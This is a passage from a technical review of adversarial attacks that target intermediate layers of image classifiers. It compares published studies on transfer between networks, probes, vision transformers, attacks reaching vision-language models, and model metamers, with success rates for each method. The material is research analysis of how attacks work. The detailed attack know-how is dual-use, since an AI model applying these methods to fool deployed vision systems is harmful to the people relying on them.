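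Attacking all exits jointly does more damage overall than attacking just one. In a three-exit network on CIFAR-10, the most harmful single-exit attack reduced average accuracy across all exits to 45.9%, while an attack on the exits' average loss reduced it to 40.0%.

Protection also seems to be local. In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network with three outputs on handwritten digits, using adversarial examples made only for the last output. The network was 98.1% accurate under attacks on the neighbouring output, but only 60.5% accurate under attacks on the earliest output. These figures are for the whole system, which answers from the first output that is confident enough, so they do not show how often each output was wrong.

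### What an early attack does later on

Inkawhich and colleagues followed perturbations through the network with the auxiliary classifiers from their Feature Distribution Attack. They defined disruption at layer l as the rise in the estimated probability of the target class t:

disruption = p(t | f_l(x′)) − p(t | f_l(x)).

If an attack raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.82, the disruption is 0.80. The experiments used ImageNet, a budget of 16/255, and attacks built on DenseNet-121, VGG19 and ResNet-50, three convolutional networks of different designs. Disruption was measured in both the attacked network and the other two.

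Attacks built at early layers disrupted those layers most and deeper layers less. An image whose early activations resemble the target class may therefore not be classified as that class. Attacks on the class scores were most disruptive in the last layers of the source network, but not necessarily in the last layers of the victim networks. The attacks that transferred best were built at intermediate layers and were highly disruptive throughout both the source and victim networks.

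Attacks on early layers still caused many errors in the victim networks. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that later layers amplify the early disturbance, but not toward any particular class. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a bulldog the probabilities 0.90 for "bulldog", 0.05 for another breed and 0.01 for "cannon". If an attack aimed at "cannon" changes these to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.03, the disruption is only 0.02, but the network now picks the wrong breed. Low disruption in late layers therefore doesn't mean the attack left them unaffected.

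### Comparing the two studies

Both studies found that a wrong class introduced in an early layer tends to fade with depth. They seem to disagree about whether the correct class survives, but the two experiments differed in almost every respect. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's study, probes on late layers stayed accurate after attacks on early layers, while Inkawhich and colleagues' victim networks often gave wrong answers.

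| | Fort and Lakshminarayanan | Inkawhich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective at the layer | Fool a linear probe | Raise the target class's probability and move away from the clean activations |
| Budget | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Images | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Networks | ResNet152 | DenseNet-121, VGG19, ResNet-50 |
| Earliest layer attacked | Layer 0 | Between about a seventh and a half of the way through |
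| Measure of late damage | Accuracy of late probes in the same network | Target-class probability in all three networks, errors in the victims |

The attack's objective probably matters a lot. The distance term in Inkawhich and colleagues' attack has a weight of only 10⁻⁶, but the attack uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient. Once the auxiliary classifier is almost certain of the target class, its gradient nearly vanishes, and the distance term can then determine the direction of the remaining steps. At early layers, the version with this term caused more errors than the other two versions. In separate untargeted tests, the objective most like an attack on a probe was lowering the correct class's probability at a layer, without a distance term. It often worked less well than an ordinary output-layer attack. Maximising distance alone was the best attack from DenseNet-121, but only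 by a small margin.

"Early" also means different things in the two studies. Inkawhich and colleagues number their layers from 0, but their layer 0 is the ninth of VGG19's 19 layers with weights, the fourth of ResNet-50's 16 residual blocks and the eighth of DenseNet-121's 58 dense layers. This suggests that some attacks called early in one study would count as middle-layer attacks in the other. Inkawhich and colleagues left out the first part of VGG19 because perturbing it had been shown to have very little effect on classification, which agrees with Fort and Lakshminarayanan.

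The larger budget must also account for some of the difference. If the network is nearly linear around the image, doubling the pixel change doubles the disturbance in every later layer. In Inkawhich and colleagues' untargeted tests, their attack with both terms, aimed at the best layer, produced an average error rate of 37% at 4/255 and 79% at 8/255. A budget of 8/255 is therefore enough for an attack on features to do great damage, but these rates come from the most effective layers, and attacks on early layers may need a larger budget.

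Errors are easier to cause on ImageNet. Turning one breed of dog into another counts as an error there, but CIFAR-10 labels both breeds "dog". Which network the errors were counted in does not help to explain the disagreement. Attacks usually weaken when they move to another network, so the damage from attacks on early layers is more surprising when it is measured in the victim networks.

Objective and layer position look like the main reasons, but neither study varied one factor while holding the rest fixed. Researchers could do so on a single ImageNet network by attacking its earliest layers and the layers that Inkawhich and colleagues call early. They would use three objectives (fooling a probe, maximising distance, and both together) at perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They would record the correct and target classes at every later probe, as well as the network's own prediction.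 They would then score that prediction once with all 1,000 categories and once with the categories merged into broad groups.

If only the distance attacks changed the final answer, the attack objective would explain why the two studies got different results. If attacks did harm only above 8/255, that would point to the perturbation budget, and if the errors disappeared after merging categories, that would point to the fine categories. If attacks on the very first layers were harmless but attacks a quarter of the way into the network were not, the results would differ because the studies attacked different parts of the hierarchy.

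### What a probe can and cannot show

Later layers may not use the information that a probe reads. Suppose a layer has two activations, both positive for dogs and negative for cars. The probe uses only the first, and the later layers use only the second. A photograph of a dog gives (2, 1). An attack on the final answer changes this to (2, −1), so the network classifies the dog as a car while the probe still gives "dog". An attack on the probe changes the activations to (−1, 1), so the probe gives "car" while the network's answer stays correct. Each attack changes only one of the two answers because the probe and the later layers use different activations.

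In a plain chain of layers, an attack that changes the final answer must also change the activations in every earlier layer, in a way that the later layers turn into a mistake. An accurate early probe means only that this change did not affect the probe's weighted sum. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's first experiment therefore shows that the original class remains readable in most layers, but not that those layers are undisturbed.

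The earliest probes are especially doubtful substitutes for the network itself. A ResNet's first convolution turns a 224 by 224 image into 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 activations, so a linear probe there with ten classes has about 8 million weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, too few to determine many of those weights precisely. An attacker can exploit these weights, which have no equivalent in the rest of the network. If an attack reduces a probe's accuracy to zero at layer 0, the probe may therefore be more to blame than the edge detectors.

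Inkawhich and colleagues tested how closely their auxiliary classifiers match the network. For ten classes, they turned the auxiliary scores into probabilities q_c and the network's own scores into probabilities p_c, then computed the discrepancy

Σ_c q_c · log(q_c / p_c),

which is zero if the two agree exactly. Averaged over 500 images, early classifiers had little in common with the network's output and late ones agreed with it closely. Maps of which pixels mattered also differed. The early classifiers responded to large areas across the whole image, while later ones concentrated on regions that also mattered to the final layer. An attack on an early auxiliary classifier may therefore change evidence that the network's decision hardly uses.

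A more powerful probe doesn't solve the problem, because it can extract the class in ways that the network does not. Its training is also less predictable. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which suggested trying probes on adversarial examples, notes that probes with several layers lose convexity. Without convexity, training can get stuck in an inferior local optimum. This can happen with Inkawhich and colleagues' classifiers, which have two hidden layers, but not with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's linear probes.

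### Evidence from transformers

Results for vision transformers fit the first half of the pattern, in which the correct class survives in early layers. Almalik et al. (2022), in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, found that attacks strongly changed the vectors in later blocks, while those in the initial blocks stayed relatively robust. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) measures the cosine similarity between vectors for clean and attacked images. In layers 0 to 2, 80% to 100% of the vectors had a similarity of 0.8 or higher.

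That range includes fairly large changes. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63 of their length. Even at 0.95, the difference is about 0.32.

The 2025 work also ranks units by their activation multiplied by a gradient, which, unlike a probe, takes the rest of the network into account. Among the top 2% of units, the share that are important only for the attacked image is low in layers 0 to 2, peaks at 60% to 70% in layers 9 to 11, and drops sharply in the final layer. These measurements show how a perturbation appears at successive depths. They correspond to one row of the matrix and do not show what happens in late blocks when an attacker targets an early one.

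Applying a vision transformer's final classifier to a middle block can give the wrong class even on a clean image, although the block may contain the information needed to classify it. Many of these models carry a class token, a vector that collects information from the image and feeds the final classifier. According to *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021), training uses only the last block's class token, so earlier ones do not fit that classifier. The paper therefore adds a step that adapts the earlier tokens before classifying them. Almalik et al. likewise found that intermediate class tokens did not separate the classes well enough, and trained small networks to classify from intermediate blocks.

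Replacing layers gives more direct evidence of what the network uses. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) starts with an ordinary CLIP model and gradually replaces its parts with those of two adversarially fine-tuned versions, FARE and TeCoA. On Caltech-256 photographs, the shallow layers provided most of the robustness, and replacing deeper layers as well added little. The paper suggests that robust early layers suppress the perturbation before it reaches the later ones. Because the early layers are replaced first, the experiment measures only how much the deeper layers improve robustness beyond that.

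The result is compatible with the finding that attacks barely change early blocks, because a disturbance that is small in the first blocks can still grow into a wrong answer. Such a disturbance is easiest to stop in those blocks. The failure may begin before the layer where a probe first gives the wrong class.

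## Which layers yield attacks that also fool other networks?

An attacker who has a network's weights gains little by aiming at a middle layer. Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the Intermediate Level Attack, which takes an existing perturbation and enlarges its effect at one layer. After an ordinary 20-step attack on ResNet18, the network classified 3.3% of images correctly. The Intermediate Level Attack reduced this to 1.8% when aimed at the last group of residual blocks. When aimed one group earlier, it left accuracy at 7.6%, so it was less effective than the ordinary attack. In tests with three other networks, the best layer for fooling the network used to create the attack was also one of the last two tried.

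Attacking the earlier layer group worked best against networks whose weights the attack had not used. SENet18, for example, classified 44.4% of images correctly after the ordinary attack but only 27.5% after the attack on that group. The choice of depth therefore matters mainly for transfer to other networks.

### The layer sweeps of 2019 and 2020

In a layer sweep, researchers run the same attack on each layer of a source network in turn and count how often the resulting adversarial examples fool a different network, called the victim. The sweeps described here date from 2019 and 2020 and used convolutional networks. Newer attacks outperform these methods, but the sweeps show how an attack's transfer to other networks depends on the depth of the layer it targets.

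Huang and colleagues used a small perturbation budget of 0.015, just under 4/255. For a fair comparison, they ran the ordinary attack for 20 steps and their own for 10 steps after a 10-step guide. The table shows the victims' accuracy under attack when the source was ResNet18 and their attack targeted the third of its four groups of blocks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Victim | Plain attack | Plain guide, then layer attack | Momentum attack | Momentum guide, then layer attack |
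|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 44.4% | 27.5% | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.8% | 27.7% | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% | 45.1% | 37.7% |

The gain is 17 to 23 percentage points over the plain attack but only 3 to 7 over the momentum attack. The plain guide gave better final results than the momentum guide.

An ImageNet experiment compared the layer attack with two attacks designed for transfer, using Inception-v3 as the source and a perturbation budget of 0.06. Inception-v4's accuracy was 21.5% after the attack by Zhou and colleagues, which disturbs many layers at once, and 16.3% after the layer attack. In the comparison with a method that randomly resizes the image at each step, accuracy was 50.2% after that method and 26.7% after the layer attack. The layer attack targeted a convolution before the first Inception module in these tests, so good transfer did not always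 require a late layer.

Inkawhich and colleagues tested their Activation Attack, which pushes an image's activations toward those of one target picture, at different layers of two CIFAR-10 networks. With a perturbation budget of 0.07 (about 18/255), the best layer was the last one before the classifier in DenseNet-121 and the ninth of 16 convolutional layers in VGG19. The method performed poorly on ImageNet, even in a white-box test, where the best layer of DenseNet-121 produced the chosen class in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost 100% for the momentum attack. The researchers suggest that matching a single picture's activations is not enough when the network has so many classes and decision boundaries.

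The Feature Distribution Attack of 2020 replaced the single picture with a classifier for the whole target class. Inkawhich and colleagues tested three ImageNet networks as sources, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The best layers were the 42nd of DenseNet-121's 58 dense layers, the 12th of ResNet-50's 16 residual blocks and the 14th of VGG19's 19 layers with weights. All three are between 72% and 75% of the way through their networks. For each source, the same layer worked best against every victim.

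The test first used ten classes, then all 1,000 for the two better source networks. The table gives the share of images that the victim network assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Source and victim | Momentum attack | Feature Distribution Attack | With distance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 18.1% | 30.9% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG19 | 1.4% | 15.5% | 29.0% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 2.9% | 12.6% | 24.3% |
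| ResNet-50 to VGG19 | 1.3% | 6.9% | 15.9% |

The distance term raised targeted success considerably, although the basic attack already did far better than the momentum attack.

#### Attacking several layers at once

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to several layers. Its objective averages the single-layer objectives over the chosen layers. An optional term also pushes the source network's output towards the target class.

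Trying every combination of layers would take too long, so the search was greedy. Using 200 held-out images, it found the best single layer, kept it, and tried every other layer as a partner. It kept the best pair and continued in the same way to five layers, where the gains levelled off. For ResNet-50 the search added blocks 12, 7, 9, 13 and 6, in that order. For DenseNet-121 it added dense layers 36, 18, 28, 50 and 16.

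The next table shows targeted success at 16/255. Each figure is an average over 75,000 attacks.

| Layers attacked | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | With output term | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | With output term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| 2 | 28.4% | 51.7% | 22.3% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 55.2% | 22.2% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 38.1% | 57.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| 5 | 38.6% | 57.9% | 44.4% | 50.1% |

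The single-layer figures are lower than in the earlier study, which reported 30.9% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. The newer study used a different auxiliary classifier design and started from an earlier layer of DenseNet-121. Compared with the older result, adding a second and third layer brought no gain for this pair, and all of the improvement came from the late fourth layer and the output term.

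Inkawhich and colleagues improved their results further by querying the victim network. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 100 queries per image raised the success rate from 57.9% to 70.5%, and 2,000 queries raised it to 92.9%. When they started from the momentum attack's perturbation instead, the success rate after 2,000 queries was only 14.9%.

### Choosing a layer without testing on the victim

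The best layer depended on the source network and hardly on the victim, so an attacker can look for it with two networks of their own, using one as the source and the other as a stand-in victim. The attacker then uses the same layer against the real victim. Inkawhich and colleagues chose their layers this way.

Huang and colleagues proposed a rule that needs only the source network. The attacker runs the Intermediate Level Attack at each layer in turn. After each run, they compute, for every layer l, how much larger the new disturbance is than the guide's:

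‖Δ_l‖ / ‖Δ*_l‖,

where Δ_l is the change in activations that the new attack causes and Δ*_l is the change that the guide causes. The rule is to choose the latest layer whose attack still produces a peak in this ratio.

Suppose the guide, an ordinary attack, causes changes of length 10, 20 and 40 at layers 3, 4 and 5. An attack aimed at layer 4 causes changes of 15, 40 and 60, which are 1.5, 2 and 1.5 times the guide's. An attack aimed at layer 5 causes changes of 10, 20 and 41, so the ratios stay close to 1. The attacker would choose layer 4, because the peak ratio there shows that the layer could be changed further than the ordinary attack had changed it.

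The rule picked the best layer for all three victims when ResNet18, SENet18 or DenseNet-121 was the source and the guide came from the plain or momentum attack. With GoogLeNet as the source, it picked module 5a, near the end, but the best layer was a pooling step just after module 3b. That is surprisingly early, since units in 3b of the ImageNet version of GoogLeNet respond to small patches of texture. The two layers worked almost equally well despite their very different depths. ResNet18 kept an accuracy of 34.0% under the attack from 5a and 32.7% under the attack from the earlier layer.

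GoogLeNet's best layer also changed with the guide. When Huang and colleagues took the guide from the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best layers were between modules 4d and 5a. The percentages in this test all match whole numbers of images out of 96, which suggests a sample of that size, probably too small to identify the exact layer.

Inkawhich and colleagues tried another rule for choosing a layer for the Activation Attack on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They looked for layers where images of the same digit had similar activations and images of different digits did not. Among these, they preferred layers where the attack moved an image far in a two-dimensional projection but changed its pixels relatively little. In DenseNet-121, classes were well separated only from the 44th dense layer onwards, and they chose the 50th. Targeted success, averaged over five victim networks,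 was 10.3 points higher than with the momentum attack.

For VGG19 they reported a gain of 13.4 points over the momentum attack, but about 7 points over plain projected gradient descent, the stronger baseline in that test. They did not sweep all the layers on SVHN, so their results show that the rule finds good layers but not whether it finds the best one.

### Why did middle-to-late layers do best?

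Inkawhich and colleagues based the Feature Distribution Attack on the idea that the best layer to attack is late enough to separate the classes but early enough that its features are not yet specific to one network. They drew this idea partly from the transplant experiments of Yosinski and colleagues, and looked for evidence of both conditions in their three source networks.

#### How well the classes are separated

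To measure separation, Inkawhich and colleagues counted how many tiny attack steps an image needed before an auxiliary classifier was at least 99.9% confident of a chosen class. They defined

separability = (steps to a different class) − (steps to the image's own class).

If an image needs 40 steps to reach "cannon" and 5 to reach high confidence in its own class, the separability is 35. All three networks had some separability at every layer, even near the input. DenseNet-121 generally had the most, and VGG19 had much less than the other two.

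This matches how well the networks worked as sources of attacks. In the ten-class test, average targeted success from the best layer was 34% for DenseNet-121, 18% for ResNet-50 and 2.3% for VGG19. VGG19's best layer was at about the same relative depth as the other networks' best layers, so choosing that depth is not enough to make attacks transfer well. But three networks are too few to establish a cause, and the measurement is not independent of the attack, because both use the same auxiliary classifiers and the same kind of step.

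VGG19 was a good source on SVHN, where the Activation Attack produced the chosen digit in 79% to 83% of cases across five victims. Its activations also separated the digits well from about the eighth convolutional layer onwards. VGG19's architecture alone therefore cannot explain its failure on ImageNet, and poor class separation is a plausible reason. However, the SVHN task was also easier in other ways, because it has only ten classes and the budget was slightly larger.

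#### How specific the features are to one network

Inkawhich and colleagues report that the auxiliary classifiers' agreement with the network's own output starts to rise sharply just after the layer whose attacks transfer best. They take this as evidence that later features become specific to one network, and conclude that attacks from later layers overfit the source network.

This evidence is indirect, because agreement with the source's output should rise towards the end of any network, even if two networks had identical late features. To show that features become specific to one network, researchers would have to compare the same depth in several networks.

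Inkawhich and colleagues provide more direct support by comparing attacks on several layers of a single network with output-layer attacks on ensembles of up to five networks. Adding a network to the ensemble usually improved transfer, especially when it belonged to the victim's family, such as VGG19 for a VGG16 victim. Even so, the multi-layer attacks on a single network beat the ensembles in almost all cases.

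Adding the output term doubled the success of single-layer attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. The researchers observed that, without this term, activations could resemble the target class in the middle layers but lose the resemblance in the last few. An attack on the output layer alone overfits the source network, but information from that layer seems to help fool other networks when it only has to complete an attack on the middle layers.

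Including the output term helps only if the source and victim networks use similar classes. In one test, the source sorted images into 1,000 categories and the victim into 15 broader groups. Attacks using five layers succeeded 45.5% of the time without the output term and 36.3% with it. The momentum attack, which uses only the output, succeeded 3.3% of the time. The last layers may therefore be specific partly because of the set of labels and not the network's design.

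The best depth to attack may also depend on the number of classes. For a ResNet-50 trained on 15 groups, the greedy search chose the 14th of 16 blocks first, compared with the 12th for 1,000 classes. In DenseNet-121, the best layer for CIFAR-10's ten classes was the last dense layer, while the ImageNet studies chose the 42nd and 36th layers. With few classes, different networks may stay similar until near the output. However, the DenseNet studies used different attacks, and no experiment here varied only the number of classes.

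#### Direction and flatness

Huang and colleagues explain which depth is best to attack without assuming that features change from shared to specific. They define the best transfer direction as the direction of the perturbation, within the budget, that fools the most networks in a large collection. They estimated it with a perturbation that fooled four networks at once. The angle between this estimate and an ordinary attack's effect shrank with depth, so the ordinary attack is closer to the best transfer direction in later layers.

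The attack assumes a flat decision boundary, and this assumption also becomes more accurate with depth. In the last layers, however, it holds for the source network but probably not for most other networks. Attacks transfer best from the layer just before this drawback outweighs the two advantages.

To test for this drawback, Huang and colleagues added three layers near the end of ResNet18. In one version the new layers were linear, and in the other a nonlinear step followed each of them. Transfer declined less towards the end of the nonlinear version. This agrees with their explanation, although the change also gave the network a different function to learn. Their evidence for the claim about direction is partly circular, because they estimated the best direction from the same four networks on which they tested transfer.

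*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) argues that the attack often fails to follow its guide, and proposes mixing clean and adversarial activations while computing the gradient instead.

The two explanations fit different attacks. The Intermediate Level Attack needs a guide, so its best depth can depend on how good that guide is. GoogLeNet's shifting best layer suggests that it does. The Feature Distribution Attack has no guide but needs separable classes. Both explanations predict that transfer peaks before the output, so finding such a peak does not favour either.

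### Do layer-targeted attacks still lead?

Many early comparisons used weak baselines. The 2020 studies, for example, ran the momentum attack for only ten steps, while newer tests of targeted attacks often use 300. Two benchmarks have since rerun attacks under uniform conditions. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) re-implemented more than 30 methods. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, grouped over a hundred methods into six families and tested each family on the same images and victim networks.

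The untargeted attacks mostly used ResNet-50 as the source, a perturbation budget of 16/255, ten steps and 1,000 images. They were tested on ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defended systems. This table gives the average success rate over all 13 and the rate on one ordinary vision transformer.

| Attack | Approach | Average | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
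| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 38.3% | 14.5% |
| P2FA | Perturbs important features, then converts the change to pixels | 69.3% | 43.7% |
| BFA | Suppresses source-specific features and strengthens transferable ones | 71.6% | 52.7% |
| MEF | Seeks perturbations whose neighbours also work | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| OPS | Applies random transformations and perturbations during the attack | 91.2% | 90.6% |

The Intermediate Level Attack performed about as well as the momentum baseline, and the follow-up by Li and colleagues did slightly worse. The method that mixes clean and adversarial activations had an average success rate above 60%, which fits the criticism that the original attack drifts from its guide direction. P2FA and BFA show that choosing features by importance also clearly helped.

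However, layer-targeted attacks no longer lead, as OPS beat the best of them, P2FA, by almost 20 points. The gap was small on convolutional networks, where P2FA succeeded in 84% to 98% of cases, and much larger on transformers. If a feature attack relies on what ResNet-50 has in common with the target networks, it should be weaker on transformers.

The averages include the source, which adds about five points for the momentum attack but less than one for OPS. They also include defended systems, where the ranking can differ from that on ordinary networks. Methods that transform the input often average gradients from many altered copies, so they can require more computation than other methods for the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues did not test combinations across families, although an attacker could transform the input and target a middle layer at the same time.

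In targeted attacks allowed 300 steps, L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, produced the chosen class in 80.5% of cases on VGG-16, with ResNet-50 as the source. The five-layer attack of 2020, using ten steps, reached 43.5% on a version of VGG-16. This isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but L2T's result shows that an attack can achieve high targeted transfer without choosing an intermediate layer.

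### Transformers and vision-language models

The advantage of attacking a layer about three quarters of the way through a network may not carry over to transformers. Raghu and colleagues found that activations in a vision transformer are similar across much of its depth. It may therefore have no comparable point where features become specific to one network.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compares layers in a small version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The attack disturbs either the class token or the patch vectors at a chosen layer. The typical pixel change was about 1% of the brightness range. Attacks on the last layer did the most damage to classification and segmentation, and attacks on middle layers did the least.

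This result does not contradict the convolutional sweeps, because the experiment tested transfer between tasks that shared one network. The classification and segmentation systems both used the output of the same DINOv2 network that the attack had targeted, so the attacker knew the network but did not need to know the task. The result therefore agrees with the white-box finding that attacking the last layers is enough. The paper does not explain why attacks on the middle layers were weak.

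Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes attacks built on a vision transformer and tested on other networks. FDAP, which makes activations in the middle layers less diverse, had an average success rate of 48.4%. SETR, which attacks classifiers attached after every block, reached 54.6%, and LL2S, the best of these attacks, reached 75.6%. LL2S changes how the source transformer computes its answer, for example by making attention sparser and shuffling attention heads. FDAP's middle-layer objective was among the weakest here, but the attacks differ in much more than the layers they target.

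*Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also modifies the source transformer instead of aiming at a chosen layer. Its attack fooled convolutional networks and transformers in 86.9% of cases on average, compared with 77.8% for the next best method. Images made on ViT-B/16, an image classifier, also affected vision-language models. On Qwen and InternVL, the two most resistant models in the test, the attack beat the next best method by 5.5% and 2.6%. The comparison does not show which layer depth is responsible for the transfer.

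For vision-language models, it matters which parts the source and victim share. If both use the same public encoder, such as CLIP, an attack on the encoder's last layer is a white-box attack on that part, even if the attacker has never seen the victim's language model. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL's weights when they attacked the vectors that pass from its vision part to its language part, so their success doesn't show which depth transfers best either. A sweep across layers could show this if the attacker built the images on one CLIP encoder and tested them on a vision-language model whose encoder had different weights and training data.

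## Can images that look nothing alike be the same to a late layer?

They can, and such images are easy to make for ordinary networks. Each layer receives only the output of the one before it, so two images with the same activations at layer l also match at every later layer.

### How a layer merges different inputs

Take images with three pixels and a layer with two units:

u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and u₂ = max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1).

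The image (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) is brightest on the left, and (0.5, 0, 0.8) on the right. Both give u₁ = 0.5, because this unit depends only on the difference between two pixels. The sums inside u₂ are −0.4 and −0.2, and the ReLU turns both into zero, so the layer outputs (0.5, 0) for both images. If the next layer scores "dog" as 2u₁ − u₂, both images score 1.

Large networks allow far more such matches. Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, reduces 154,587 input numbers to 4,096 activations in FC7, its seventh layer with weights. Very small changes to an image in at least 150,491 independent directions therefore leave FC7 unchanged. This count does not measure how different the images along those directions look.

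Two images that match at one layer also match at every later layer, though they may differ in earlier ones. The set of images that share a photograph's activations can therefore grow with depth but never shrink. Some growth is necessary, since a network has to ignore a dog's position to recognise the dog anywhere in an image. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) describes the early layers as largely invertible, meaning that their activations nearly determine the image. It matters whether the late layers ignore the same differences as people do.

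### Testing people on a network's metamers

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested this with model metamers. The researchers adjusted random noise by gradient descent until its activations at a chosen stage matched those of a natural image or sound. In networks with residual connections, they matched activations only where the branches rejoin, so that no unmatched information could bypass the chosen stage.

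Each metamer took 24,000 optimization steps. On three measures, its activations had to be closer to the original's than the activations of random pairs of training examples were to each other, in a sample of a million pairs. The network also had to assign the metamer and the original to the same class.

For the visual test, the researchers used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people identified 88.8% of the natural images, and the online participants did at least as well.

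The first experiment covered five standard networks trained on ImageNet, and a second added five trained on larger datasets. For all ten, metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, but human recognition fell with depth and was near chance at the last stages. The networks still recognised these late-stage metamers as well as they recognised the originals. People's wrong answers for late-stage metamers had no reliable pattern, so participants were not consistently seeing some other object.

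Feather and colleagues found a similar decline in two networks that identify the word in the middle of a two-second speech clip. Participants could choose from 793 words, so guessing would succeed about 0.13% of the time. They recognized far fewer words in metamers from late stages, which sounded like noise.

Four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar activations to different crops of one image, also had unrecognisable late-layer metamers, so category labels were not the cause. Training networks on stylised pictures, which makes them rely less on texture and more on shape, did not make the metamers more recognisable either.

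Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet50. Across 219 stages of visual models, people recognised a network's metamers more often when other networks did too. Many of these invariances seem to be peculiar to one trained network. If object recognition required them, other networks should share them.

### What makes metamers easier to recognise

Adversarial training made late-stage metamers easier for people to recognise in every visual model that Feather and colleagues compared with its standard version. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Other networks also recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more easily, which suggests that the training removes some of the invariances specific to a single network. Even so, people recognised late-stage metamers from every model less well than natural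 images.

The speech networks first convert sound into a cochleagram, a map of the energy in each frequency band over time. Perturbing the cochleagram during training produced more recognisable metamers than perturbing the sound wave.

Many convolutional networks shrink their activation maps by keeping only some positions, which can make fine patterns indistinguishable from coarse ones. For example, keeping every second value of the row 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0, the same result as for a row of zeros. Averaging neighbouring values first would give 0.5 for the alternating row and 0 for the row of zeros, so the two would remain different. Feather and colleagues built a version of AlexNet, LowpassAlexNet, that smooths activations before shrinking the maps. Metamers from its intermediate stages became much more recognisable, but those from the last stages hardly improved.

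#### Robustness does not predict recognisable metamers

Adversarial training improves both robustness and metamers, but the two may not measure the same thing. Across 26 visual models, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and recognition of final-stage metamers. Most of this correlation came from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant, though 25 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

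VOneAlexNet begins with fixed striped filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, and its training adds noise to their output. It was as robust to small perturbations as LowpassAlexNet, but people found its metamers much harder to recognise than LowpassAlexNet's.

A network can be robust without passing the metamer test, or the reverse, because the two have different requirements. Robustness requires a network to give the same answer for images that people cannot tell apart. To pass the metamer test, people must give the same answer for images that produce the same activations in the network. A network that produced identical activations for every image would be perfectly stable, but it would fail the test because all images would be metamers of each other. A network that copied its input would pass because no two different images would produce the same activations, but a classifier attached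 to it could still be easy to fool.

### Keeping the appearance and changing the representation

Feather and colleagues let the metamer's appearance vary freely. Sabour and colleagues instead alter a source image while preserving its appearance, so that its activations at a late layer closely match those of a guide image that looks entirely different.

With a limit of 10/255, the researchers tested 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs on Caffenet's layer FC7. The network never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's, although the attack had not used any labels. Other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. Altered images caused errors in 54% of cases on average when tested on a network that had not been used to make them, but the label was usually not the guide's.

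The match in activations was close but not exact. With pixel changes limited to 10/255, the altered image's distance from the guide in FC7 averaged 12% of the source image's distance. In 71% of tested pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in FC7 among the natural images.

Sabour and colleagues also compared these images with adversarial examples that target only the class label. By two statistical tests, the activations of their own images looked typical of natural images near the guide, while those of the label-based examples were less typical of the activations around them. A layer-targeted attack can therefore produce activations that seem normal for the wrong object, which makes it harder to detect from a single late layer.

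Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples does not easily account for these matches. When Sabour and colleagues repeated the optimisation on a linear approximation of the network around the source image, the distance to the guide never fell below about 80% of its starting value. With the full network, it could fall to 50% or less across a wide range of layers. Nonlinear behaviour therefore seems important for these matches, even if an ordinary change of label doesn't require it.

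The attack also works without training. When Sabour and colleagues gave Caffenet random weights that preserve lengths and angles as far as possible, the remaining distance in FC7 was again 12%. With ordinary random weights it was 26%. An untrained network has not learned any object categories, so the ability to match activations seems to come partly from the architecture. For some handwritten digits and low-resolution images, however, the pixel limit had to be so large that traces of the guide became visible.

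*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that it is also straightforward to construct images with drastically different content but nearly identical activations in the penultimate layer, which feeds the final linear classifier. Distance in a late layer is therefore an unreliable measure of how similar two images look, even if it works well for ordinary photographs.

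### Fooling images match only the answer

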